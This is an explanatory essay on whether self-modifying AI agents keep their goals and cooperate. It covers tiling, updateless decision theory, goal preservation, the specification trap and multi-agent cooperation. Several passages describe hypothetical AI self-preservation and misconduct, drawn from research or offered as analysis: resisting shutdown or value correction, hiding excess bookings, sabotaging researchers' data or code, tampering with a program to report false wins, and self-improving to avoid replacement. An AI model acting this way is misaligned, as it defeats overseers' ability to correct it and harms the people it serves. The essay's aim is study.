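Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless line of agents whose reasoning never falls below a fixed strength, though neither is a sensible way for a real agent to think. In the first, agent n trusts the next agent as long as n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The agents can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all of them. As a side effect, they conclude that set theory does contain a contradiction. The second uses an unspecified number k. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor concludes that it is safe for k − 1. An outsider can see that k may be as large as we like, but it is unclear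 what k would mean to the agent.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, Demski reports losing interest in the proof-based approach for this reason. Demski would rather show that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than have an agent prove that each action is safe.

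### Acting as one would have committed to act

Agents that weigh probabilities can still have reason to rewrite themselves if their way of making decisions leads to bad outcomes for them. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a human moves first and an AI responds, the human will defect if they can predict that the AI would betray them. Before the game, the AI would therefore want to become an agent that repays cooperation.

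Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive. An agent that follows UDT does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. A policy of repaying cooperation is worth 3 and a policy of always defecting is worth 1, so the agent repays cooperation even when it could get 5 by defecting. It does this only because the human's choice depends on its policy, and it would defect if the human couldn't predict it at all.

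Demski and colleagues illustrate UDT with counterfactual mugging. A being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, but a policy of paying earns $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). UDT recommends paying, while causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular alternatives, recommend refusing. Agents that follow those theories also can't credibly threaten costly punishment for a breach of contract, because they would see no point in carrying it out after the breach.

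*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) shows how an agent using UDT can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because one algorithm determines both choices. If either copy then modifies itself, this reason to cooperate may disappear.

### Proofs that self-modification gains nothing

In the formal model of Demski and colleagues, the agent's observations include its memory. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to act in a particular way in some other situation. Each self-modifying action has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

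The effective policy of π, written eff(π), behaves outwardly the same as π but never self-modifies. Suppose an agent's policy is to cooperate on Friday, but also to rewrite itself on Monday so that it will defect on Friday instead. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewrite itself on Monday and to defect on Friday.

The proofs rest on an assumption called Policy Fairness:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility.

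An agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because otherwise an environment could penalize agents for not modifying themselves.

UDT 1.1, the later of the two versions of UDT that Dai proposed, picks the whole policy with the highest expected utility. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, because every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative that leaves the agent as it is. For any policy π that includes self-modification, that alternative is eff(π). It includes no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy, and by Policy Fairness it is as good as π.

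Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in a single calculation, so it never has to trust itself at another time. No powerful agent could plan for every possible situation this way, and the result does not meet the Vingean principle.

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, is more realistic because it chooses only the action for the current observation, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before the second. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability g, pressing green is worth 10g and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g), so it presses red whenever g is below one third. The agent is playing a stag hunt with itself at another time, and it would gain by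 rewriting itself to use UDT 1.1.

Demski and colleagues first exclude such traps by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own actions. If the agent strictly preferred a self-modifying action in some situation, its effective policy would be just as good overall. By the assumption, the agent would then have to rate the harmless counterpart at least as highly, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent trusts itself here only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

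In another theorem for UDT 1.0, the agent reasons about how it decides. Suppose it considers a modification that would force its later self to do b.

1. Forcing b is worth the same as pretending to do so and then doing b anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present action that modifies nothing and a later action.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later self takes whichever action belongs to the best combination, although it doesn't yet know which action that is.
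4. It expects its later self to find that action by applying UDT 1.0.
5. It knows that its later self will apply UDT 1.0, so it has nothing to gain by forcing b.

This satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent knows how its later self will decide without knowing the decision. But step 3 requires the agent to know exactly how good the later action will be, or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that this requirement almost breaks the principle. The agent must also hold consistent beliefs about its own beliefs, and the framework they suggest for this is not computationally feasible.

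The theorem also restricts each modification to one response in one situation, and no modification may force another. Retraining a neural network can change its responses to almost everything, so the theorem doesn't cover one of the main ways AI models change. Demski and colleagues expect to loosen this restriction considerably but not to remove it. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

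All these theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still rewrite itself. They also apply to uncooperative policies. An agent that would gain by betraying its partner can defect without modifying itself first. Tiling therefore preserves cooperation only if cooperating is already the agent's best policy.

Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate category of self-modifying actions that always work as intended. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. Demski regards this as an incremental improvement, but it fits current AI agents much better. For example, the customer-service agent described by Shao and colleagues changed its policy just by storing conversations and ratings.

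### Agents that have not finished thinking

Real agents also don't have time to work out everything that follows from what they know. Reflective oracles, an earlier mathematical tool for agents that reason about themselves, avoid this problem by letting an agent look up the result of any computation, including its own future decisions. This makes trust easy, but no real computer can look up results this way.

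A more realistic framework is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and improves these probabilities with more computation. Its beliefs may be inconsistent for a while, but not in ways that someone betting against it could easily exploit. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction to make decisions.

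Combining logical induction with UDT is difficult. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to at the start, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. An agent that relied on those beliefs could keep its commitments perfectly and still treat its partners badly, because it made the commitments before it understood anything about the partners.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want instead with another version of the coin problem, in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. UDT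 1.1 gets both cases right. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they have only conjectures about how to achieve this. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes a related attempt to let an updateless agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on everything it sees.

### Partners who reward readable code

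Policy Fairness conflicts with cooperation that depends on reading code. Suppose an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a FairBot with a limited proof search. The agent cooperates, but its code is so tangled that FairBot can't find a proof that it will, so FairBot defects and the agent gets 0. If the agent had first rewritten its code to be readable, without changing what it does in any situation, both would have cooperated and each got 3.

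The two versions of the agent behave identically but get different payoffs, so Policy Fairness is false in this game. With tangled code, the agent's best option is to defect and get 1. It would therefore give up any amount of payoff below 2 to make itself readable, and the theorems no longer rule out a motive to self-modify. Demski and colleagues don't discuss this example, which is an inference from their definitions. They might reply that a partner who could read the resulting code could tell a pretended rewrite from a real one. But then the harmless counterpart that their model requires doesn't exist, and the theorems still don't apply.

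This motive is good for the partner, but others may not be. A partner who cooperates with any code that looks friendly gives the agent a reason to make its code look friendly. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an extreme case, the "mind police", in which a powerful being destroys every agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. An agent that used this theory would have a strong reason to abandon it beforehand, however well the theory worked elsewhere. An agent's motives also become harder to predict if it meets many partners who each reward something different.

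### Trust between humans and AI systems

Demski and colleagues' definition of trust can apply to two agents or to the same agent at two different times. They describe four uses for the definition.

| Who trusts | Whom | What trust would mean |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Its successor | It has no wish to remove the successor's safety properties |
| Any agent | Its later self | It has no wish to switch to another way of making decisions |
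| Humans | An AI system | They would have no cause to wish that they had built it differently |
| An AI system | Humans | It is content to let them make their own decisions |

Corrigibility, which means not interfering when people try to correct an AI system or shut it down, can be modelled as the system's trust in humans. An AI might prevent a shutdown by disabling the switch or persuading the operator not to use it, or it might manipulate the operator into pressing it. In each case it would be trying to change a human decision, which an agent that trusts someone in this sense doesn't want to do. The Vingean principle applies too, since the AI would have to accept human decisions that it couldn't predict.

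The existing theorems don't show that an AI would have this kind of trust. In the proofs, the agent and its later self share a utility function and initial beliefs, but an AI and the person about to shut it down may share neither. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski points out that a standard model of how AI might learn human values assumes that people already know their values. Demski hopes to describe an AI that can defer to people who are unsure of their values, and suspects that this would solve corrigibility, but the theory doesn't exist yet.

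Tiling matters even if developers never intend to let an AI modify itself. Demski argues that if a system would remove its safety constraints whenever it could, its developers are effectively in a fight with it and have to make sure it never gets the chance.

### Self-modification as a game between versions

*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that cooperation with other agents and stable self-modification are the same problem. Whether an AI is dealing with another AI or building a successor, it has to make sure that the other agent's actions will serve its own goals. In both cases, the other agent is at least as complex as the AI itself, and the AI can't fully understand it. The AI might as well evaluate a proposed self-modification with the code it uses for games against others. If this is right, neither problem can be much easier than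 the other, and a good theory of cooperation would also solve self-modification.

Some commenters on the post objected that an AI knows much more about a successor than about a stranger. It chooses the successor's goal and can test the successor in a simulation it controls, whereas a stranger can hand over fake source code. Others replied that parents have only a vague idea of what their children will want, and that a successor becomes a separate agent as soon as it has experiences its predecessor hasn't had. A much more capable successor might also realise it is in a simulation.

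The two problems also differ in their incentives. Two strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma have conflicting interests by definition, whereas an agent and its successor have none if the successor shares the agent's goals. But if their goals drift apart, an agent that will no longer exist can't threaten to stop cooperating later, as a stranger could.

Agents can also cooperate by building a successor together. One participant in the discussion suggested that two rival AIs could avoid a war by designing a joint AI, building it where both could watch, gradually handing it their resources and then shutting down. The joint AI would weight each side's goals according to how a war would probably have gone. Sceptics replied that each AI would have reason to exaggerate its strength, that revealing a secret advantage might destroy that advantage, and that either AI could cheat when both were supposed to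 shut down.

Successive versions of one agent can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* discusses the psychiatrist George Ainslie's view of willpower as a bargain between a person's present and future selves. Someone who has resisted temptation before expects to resist it again, which makes resisting worthwhile now, while someone with a history of giving in expects to give in again and stops making commitments.

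Something similar can happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ at 0.9, a partner who plays grim trigger, and an agent that values its successors' payoffs as much as its own. Suppose the agent expects its next version to defect. If the partner doesn't suspect this, cooperating now is still better, with a total payoff of 15.6 compared with 14 for defecting now. But if the partner also expects the next version to defect, and plans to defect from the next round onward, cooperating now yields only 12, so the agent does better to defect at once. Doubts about the next version can therefore end cooperation with the current one, even if the next version would have cooperated with a partner who trusted it.

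Demski still expects ideas like Löb's theorem to be useful for cooperation between agents, and is optimistic about a related result called Payor's lemma. With □X again meaning that there is a proof of X, the lemma is:

If we can prove □(□X → X) → X, then we can prove X.

Let X be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of X would lead to X. The condition of the lemma then holds, so all of them cooperate. The proof takes only a few steps:

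1. X → (□X → X), because if X is true, it is true whatever else holds.
2. □X → □(□X → X), because anyone with a proof of X can extend it using line 1.
3. □X → X, from line 2 and the condition of the lemma.
4. □(□X → X), because line 3 is now proved.
5. X, from line 4 and the condition of the lemma.

Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, this one doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself. Demski hopes the lemma will make this kind of cooperation more robust.

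### Why an AI might choose not to improve itself

An AI that can't be confident in its successor might decide not to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a more capable system threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons it threatens people. Most forecasts of dangerous AI assume that AIs will want to improve themselves, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

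Salib's example is an AI that makes paperclips. If it gives a successor its own goal, to produce as many paperclips as it can itself, the two will compete for the same metal. The AI could instead train the successor with the very same objective function, so that both are rewarded for the same paperclips. But an AI may learn to value something other than what its developers rewarded in training. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, while the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor would then make more paperclips, but this would be a disaster for the first AI because it values the bending. The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

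Researchers observed this kind of mismatch in an experiment that Salib describes. Developers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk of self-improvement, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore stop at that level until it could align its successors, which would give people time to solve alignment first. It would be more dangerous if an AI learned to align successors early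 and then improved itself without pausing. Salib answers that if alignment were easy enough for this to be likely, people would probably solve it soon too.

Competition could push AIs to improve themselves even if none of them wanted to. Salib thinks they might avoid such a race because they could read one another's code and because only a few systems would be able to improve themselves at first. But the same fear that held an AI back from improving itself could also turn it against the people it worked with. It might try to stop researchers from building better AI, for example by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code.

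The strength of this restraint depends on what the AI stands to gain and lose. Suppose an improved version would achieve three times as much of the AI's goal as the current version if it were aligned, and nothing otherwise. The AI should then improve itself if the chance of alignment is above one third. But if it expects a 70 percent chance that its developers will soon replace it, and thinks an improved version could prevent this, a chance of alignment above one tenth is enough. An AI that trusts its developers to keep it running has more reason to be cautious. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter similarly expected early AIs to take risky shortcuts because they would be racing against rivals.

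An AI could also avoid Salib's problem by improving its tools, notes or workflow instead of its weights. These changes seem less likely to create a rival, so an AI might make many of them without much concern. But Shao and colleagues found in experiments that these changes can make an agent less safe too.

Salib wrote in 2024, when GPT-4 was not yet very good at AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, and progress has not levelled off. This is a weak test of the argument, though, because people still direct the work. Successful research on tiling could also remove the restraint that Salib describes. An AI that knew how to build successors it could trust would no longer have a reason to wait, and those successors would keep its goals whether or not those goals were good for people.

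## How staying cooperative differs from following fixed values

A more direct way to make a self-modifying agent safe is fixed value specification, which means giving it a goal, reward function or set of principles that nobody revises afterwards. Developers choose good values and rely on the agent to keep them. This approach is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on incentives. An agent that cooperates because it benefits from doing so may stop when partners monitor it less closely, or when it becomes powerful enough to do without them. An agent that cares about people for their own sake has no reason to betray them in either case, and would treat them well even if they had nothing to offer it. If agents also tend to protect their own goals, developers only need to get the values right once.

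### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent judges every action, including changing itself, by its current goals. Improving its algorithms will help with those goals for as long as it exists, but changing the goals will do them lasting harm because every later version will work towards something else. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, either through a random error or at an arsonist's suggestion. An agent that foresaw this danger would write its goals down explicitly and guard them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists people who want it to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

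Omohundro doubts that developers could simply prevent self-modification. An agent without access to its own code could build a second program to do what it can't, or add a new layer of software and rewrite that layer instead. If developers made it averse to changing its code, it would treat the aversion as an obstacle to work around.

Goal preservation has exceptions. An agent might change a utility function that referred to itself in a peculiar way, or delete unused parts of a very large one to save memory. It might also add a desire for revenge and show this to potential attackers, a commitment much like those Miller and colleagues describe. Omohundro adds that agents under pressure may give up part of their goals to save the rest. A system that had run out of money might accept payment to start promoting a company's products, and one that had lost a war might accept new goals to avoid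 destruction. In most of the realistic exceptions, other agents respond to what the agent wants, so goal preservation is least certain in the strategic situations where partners most need to rely on it.

An agent's drive to preserve its goals would also protect harmful ones. Omohundro, who made the best-known argument for goal preservation, describes a chess robot that resists being switched off and steals computing power so it can play more chess. He therefore recommends combining cooperative goals with laws and enforcement instead of relying on values alone.

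### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and finds that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In the model, each action both does something in the world and sets the policy or utility function the agent will have in the next round. A utility function scores each round between 0 and 1, and δ discounts later rounds as usual.

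- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and correctly predicts that its new policy will choose its later actions.

For a realistic agent, the value of an action is the expected value of

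u_t(h) + δV(h, π_t+1)

where u_t is its current utility function, h is the history up to and including this round, and V is the value, also measured by u_t, of letting the next policy π_t+1 take over. An ignorant agent uses its current policy π_t in place of π_t+1. A hedonistic agent uses u_t+1 in place of u_t, and does the same in every later round.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent now averages 0.6 a round, δ is 0.9, and after the change it would play carelessly and score 0.1 a round by its original utility function. The three agents would value the choice as follows.

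| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because doing so gives it a value of 10, the highest any agent could have at this δ. At worst, it would then care only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may damage itself by accident, and only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse.

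Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation some chance of happening, so adopting a policy that would do worse after any of them would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent won't do that. Its next version is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to that version's choice of successor. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself.

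Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function. Many current agents fail the first condition. The customer-service agent that gives refunds in Shao and colleagues' paper is closest to the type Everitt and colleagues call ignorant, because it changes its policy without predicting the change.

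The proof also assumes that the agent's changes to itself don't affect what it observes, except through the actions they lead to. A partner that reads the agent's code and responds to it breaks this assumption. A realistic agent might change its goals to win such a partner's trust, as Miller and colleagues expect. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false victories.

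### Mistakes that the agent preserves

"Harmless" in this theorem means harmless according to the original utility function, which Everitt and colleagues assume is correct. If developers find a mistake in that function and try to fix it, the agent will resist because the fix is harmful according to the original function.

Suppose developers want an AI agent to book tables at restaurants where its users would like to eat, but they reward it for the number of confirmed bookings. It learns to make ten bookings a night for a user who needs one. The developers propose a new utility function under which it would make only one. This would cut the number of bookings, which the agent currently values, by 90 percent, so it has a strong reason to hide the extra bookings or prevent the update.

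Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning people's values changes an agent's utility function, a realistic version of the agent will want to stop learning, because its future self would pursue something different. They also note that it may stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run. Without exploration, the agent could be stuck with a false picture of the world. If an agent perfectly preserves its goals, its safety is therefore limited by how well its developers first specified them.

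### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no first attempt at specifying values can be good enough for a highly capable, autonomous system. One reason is David Hume's is-ought gap, which means that facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Someone who prefers the first answer may be acting on a moral conviction or a passing mood, or may have misread the second, but the training data looks the same in each case.

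Human values may also have no common scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can conflict with no correct way to weigh them. A utility function has to rank every pair of outcomes, so it would give an answer even where no correct one exists. Developers can keep several objectives separate and discard any option that is worse than another on all of them, but the agent must still choose among the remaining options. Written principles have the same problem, because telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when the two conflict.

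Finally, a capable AI changes the world for which its developers wrote its values. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem and gives the example of an assistant that must get its users' consent before it does anything important. When the developers write this rule, consent means explicit approval. As the assistant becomes part of users' daily lives, they grow attached to it and start to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still follows the rule as written, but the developers had no reason to distinguish ordinary approval from approval that comes from attachment to an AI.

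According to Spizzirri, these problems undermine one another's solutions. More data on people's choices would help most if those choices reflected consistent values. Keeping several objectives would help if they kept their meaning as the world changed. New data could track those changes if people already had the concepts to describe them.

Spizzirri accepts that every system needs some specification, but sees a problem in closing it to revision. Developers can close a system in four respects: its weights, its objective, human oversight of it, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. A system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its weights keep changing, so retraining a model every month on fresh preferences only replaces one fixed target with another. An open specification would let the agent's objective and its understanding of terms such as "consent"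 change through its continuing dealings with people.

The argument from new situations is the most convincing of the three. The other two also apply to open specifications, since people's reactions next year will also be facts about what they prefer, and an open system still has to choose between conflicting values. Spizzirri concedes both points and claims only that an open system could revise its answers. Spizzirri also cites findings by Lynch and colleagues that AI models with tools and autonomy misbehaved more than ordinary tests suggested. These findings fit the theory, but the models might have learned bad values from the start.

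People could manipulate an open agent, or its values could drift away from theirs. For example, an agent that can revise its concept of consent might settle on a version that suits it. Spizzirri admits that checking for such problems is at least as hard as checking a closed specification. Spizzirri considers closed specifications adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. The difficult cases are agents that act on their own, which include most agents that can substantially modify themselves.

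### When every agent meets its specification

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a system can meet its specification perfectly, including any values in it, and still help produce a bad result. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027 when three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand seems high. Although each system does what its objective requires, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

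Trivedi and colleagues call the usual way of building AI solipsistic, because developers train and test a system as if the rest of the world won't respond to it. They define two terms for what happens when the world does respond:

- Endogenous non-stationarity occurs when releasing a policy changes how the environment behaves, or changes the measure the system uses as its reward, because other agents adapt to the policy.
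- The train–test–deploy gap is the systematic difference between how well a policy performs on past data and how well it performs once others have responded to it.

For instance, a booking agent might learn from past records that holding five tables for each user raises the chance of getting a good one from 60 to 90 percent. After its release, other agents do the same and restaurants start to overbook, so its success rate falls to 40 percent, even though it learned correctly from its data. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the more an agent exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable agents to provoke stronger responses.

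These responses come from people, institutions and other algorithms, and some are slow. In another example, radiologists who train with an AI system learn to spot what it detects, while experienced colleagues lose some of their unaided skill. Both groups then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. Its accuracy, measured by their agreement, could keep rising while fewer people can notice its mistakes.

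Trivedi and colleagues argue that getting better at predicting how others will adapt would not be enough for an AI. No past data can show how people will respond to a system that has never existed, people may respond to the prediction itself, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. These reasons are persuasive for a system's first release, but developers would learn a good deal from later ones. The paper also argues that even if an AI predicted everyone's response correctly, people would still be entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, and an arrangement that denied them one might lose their support.

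Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and moves away from bad ones, which is close to what game theorists call equilibrium selection. They recommend testing AI systems with partners that adapt to them, so that a score reflects how the whole group fares. They also consider the objection that one well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting ones. They reply that it would still have to deal with people and institutions, and that nothing would check it if its alignment were slightly wrong.

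Good values still matter, because shared values remove the temptation to defect. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of two agents that each provide half of a service, a bonus for undercutting drives quality down to 0. If both agents cared only about the quality of the service, neither would have a reason to undercut, and top quality would be an equilibrium. Zero quality would also be an equilibrium, because neither agent could improve the service by raising the quality of its own half alone, but two agents that can talk should find it fairly easy to agree on the better equilibrium. The San Francisco case, where each agent faithfully serves different people, is harder.

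### One booking agent under both approaches

Suppose two restaurant-booking agents serve different users and face Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. An agent cooperates by reserving only the tables it needs and defects by reserving extra ones. The restaurants allow free cancellation, so extra bookings break no rule.

| | Fixed values | Cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| What developers fix | The agent's goal, such as getting its users good tables within the restaurants' rules | The conditions that make cooperation worthwhile, such as shared booking records, penalties and a way to renegotiate |
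| What may change | Methods, tools and knowledge | The terms of the arrangement, and even the agent's goals, as long as cooperation still pays |
| What counts as failure | The agent stops pursuing the goal, or the goal was wrong | A party gains by leaving, or everyone ends up with mutual defection |

Agents can meet the standard of one approach while failing the other's. With fixed values, both agents may pursue their goals faithfully and still get a payoff of only 1 each. In a cooperative equilibrium, one agent may stop caring about diners or restaurants and still behave perfectly because it expects to get caught if it cheats. Its partners would see no change until monitoring weakened.

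The approaches also differ in how agents handle surprises. If restaurants began to charge deposits, an agent with a fixed goal would look for the best way to pursue it under the new rule. Agents in a cooperative equilibrium would have to work out whether the old terms still suited everyone, and cooperation might break down in the meantime.

### Values that include doubt and fairness

Defenders of fixed values can reply that an agent could have a fixed goal of satisfying people's wishes while being unsure what those wishes are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in 2016 as the assistance game, in which a person and an AI both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The AI learns about them from what the person does.

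Suppose a booking agent could cancel a user's reservation to get one at a more fashionable restaurant. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the user would be pleased, worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the user would be upset, worth −20. Switching without asking has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks first, the user will agree only if the change is welcome, so asking is worth 6. The agent therefore has a reason to let the user stop it. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. When it is 95 percent sure, asking is worth 9.5 and switching without asking is worth 8.5, so the agent will stop asking if the delay reduces the value of asking by more than 1.

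An assistance game also avoids one of the problems that Everitt and colleagues identify. The agent's goal stays the same and learning changes only its beliefs about what the person wants, so it has no reason to stop learning. Spizzirri calls this a genuine improvement but objects that the agent must still assume the person has a utility function, and can be unsure only about which one. The developers also choose in advance which preferences the agent considers possible. If someone's real wishes aren't among them, the agent may become confident in a wrong answer and stop asking.

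Values can include fairness too. A booking agent that disliked taking tables from others would have less reason to make extra bookings. But two agents with different fixed ideas of fairness may fail to agree. If one agent has 80 users and the other has 20, the first may think it fair to split 100 tables 80 to 20, while the second may insist on 50 each. Both have good values, but they still need some way to settle on terms.

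### People outside the bargain

A serious objection to relying on equilibria is that they protect only those who can affect the outcome. If the two booking agents cooperated, they might divide every table in the city between them and leave none for walk-ins. Both agents would gain and neither would have a reason to leave the arrangement, so it would count as a cooperative equilibrium, even though the walk-ins aren't parties to it.

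Pricing algorithms illustrate this problem. In several studies that Trivedi and colleagues cite, the algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in some cases without communicating. Trivedi and colleagues treat this as a bad equilibrium, which it is for customers. But the high prices were profitable, so the algorithms had no incentive to stop.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that cooperative arrangements need legitimacy, because people who think an arrangement is unfair will resist it or withdraw. This gives customers, voters and workers some protection, but it doesn't protect young children or future generations, who can't withdraw. It would also do little to protect people in general if AI systems no longer needed them. Fixed values have a clear advantage here, because an agent that cares about people has reason to treat them well even if they can't retaliate.

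### Cooperation as a value

Staying cooperative may itself be a fixed value, because someone has to decide who counts as a party, what counts as a defection and when new circumstances justify new terms. Spizzirri similarly argues that theories that replace a list of values with a procedure for working them out still have to specify the procedure, and people disagree about which procedure is right. An agent that perfectly preserved a faulty idea of cooperation would be as hard to correct as one that preserved a faulty goal.

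This objection shows that the two approaches differ less than they seem to, but they do still differ. People who have a voice in the procedure an agent follows can report that an outcome is bad without having to describe a good one. Developers would probably also find it easier to agree on a few rules, such as keeping agreements and accepting renegotiation, than on everything people value. But those rules would leave out anyone who has no voice in the procedure, so the agent also needs some values that don't depend on bargaining.

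### Goals that change slowly

Developers could let an agent's goals change gradually, rather than fixing them or leaving them completely open. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes metagoals, which are goals about how an agent's other goals may change. Some would make those goals become stable, while others would let them keep changing at a modest pace, which Goertzel calls moderated goal evolution.

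Goertzel expects simpler safeguards to fail in systems at or above human level. If part of an agent can't change, the parts that can may learn to work around it. The agent might also persuade or bribe someone else to alter the fixed part. A metagoal is meant to be something the agent wants to follow. Otherwise, a realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would resist even a small change to its goals.

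Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem for goals that settle down. A rule is a contraction if applying it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed proportion. Applying it repeatedly then leads to a single point that the rule leaves unchanged. If each round of self-modification removes at least a fifth of the distance between any two possible sets of goals, and the first round moves the agent's goals by one unit, the goals will never end up more than five units from where they began.

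The theorem also implies that agents with different initial goals end up with the same goals if they use the same rule. Mistakes in the initial goals would disappear, but so would anything good that the rule didn't favour. Developers would have to get the rule right instead of the goals.

Moderated goal evolution limits how fast goals change but not how far. If an agent may change its goals by 1 percent in each modification, a hundred modifications could leave it with entirely different goals, and a fast agent might make a hundred in an afternoon. To be useful to people, the limit would have to depend on how long they need to notice and respond to a change. In Goertzel's most flexible version, the agent also gradually revises how it measures change, so the limit itself could loosen.

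Small changes in goals can also have large effects, since a slight loss of patience can be enough to end cooperation under grim trigger. Goertzel acknowledges that the proofs are only sketches and that a general solution is unlikely. Goertzel also suggests mixed metagoals, under which an agent would keep its goals stable when it is very uncertain and let them develop otherwise.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

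AI companies already combine fixed principles with judgment. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight.

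According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) explains that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

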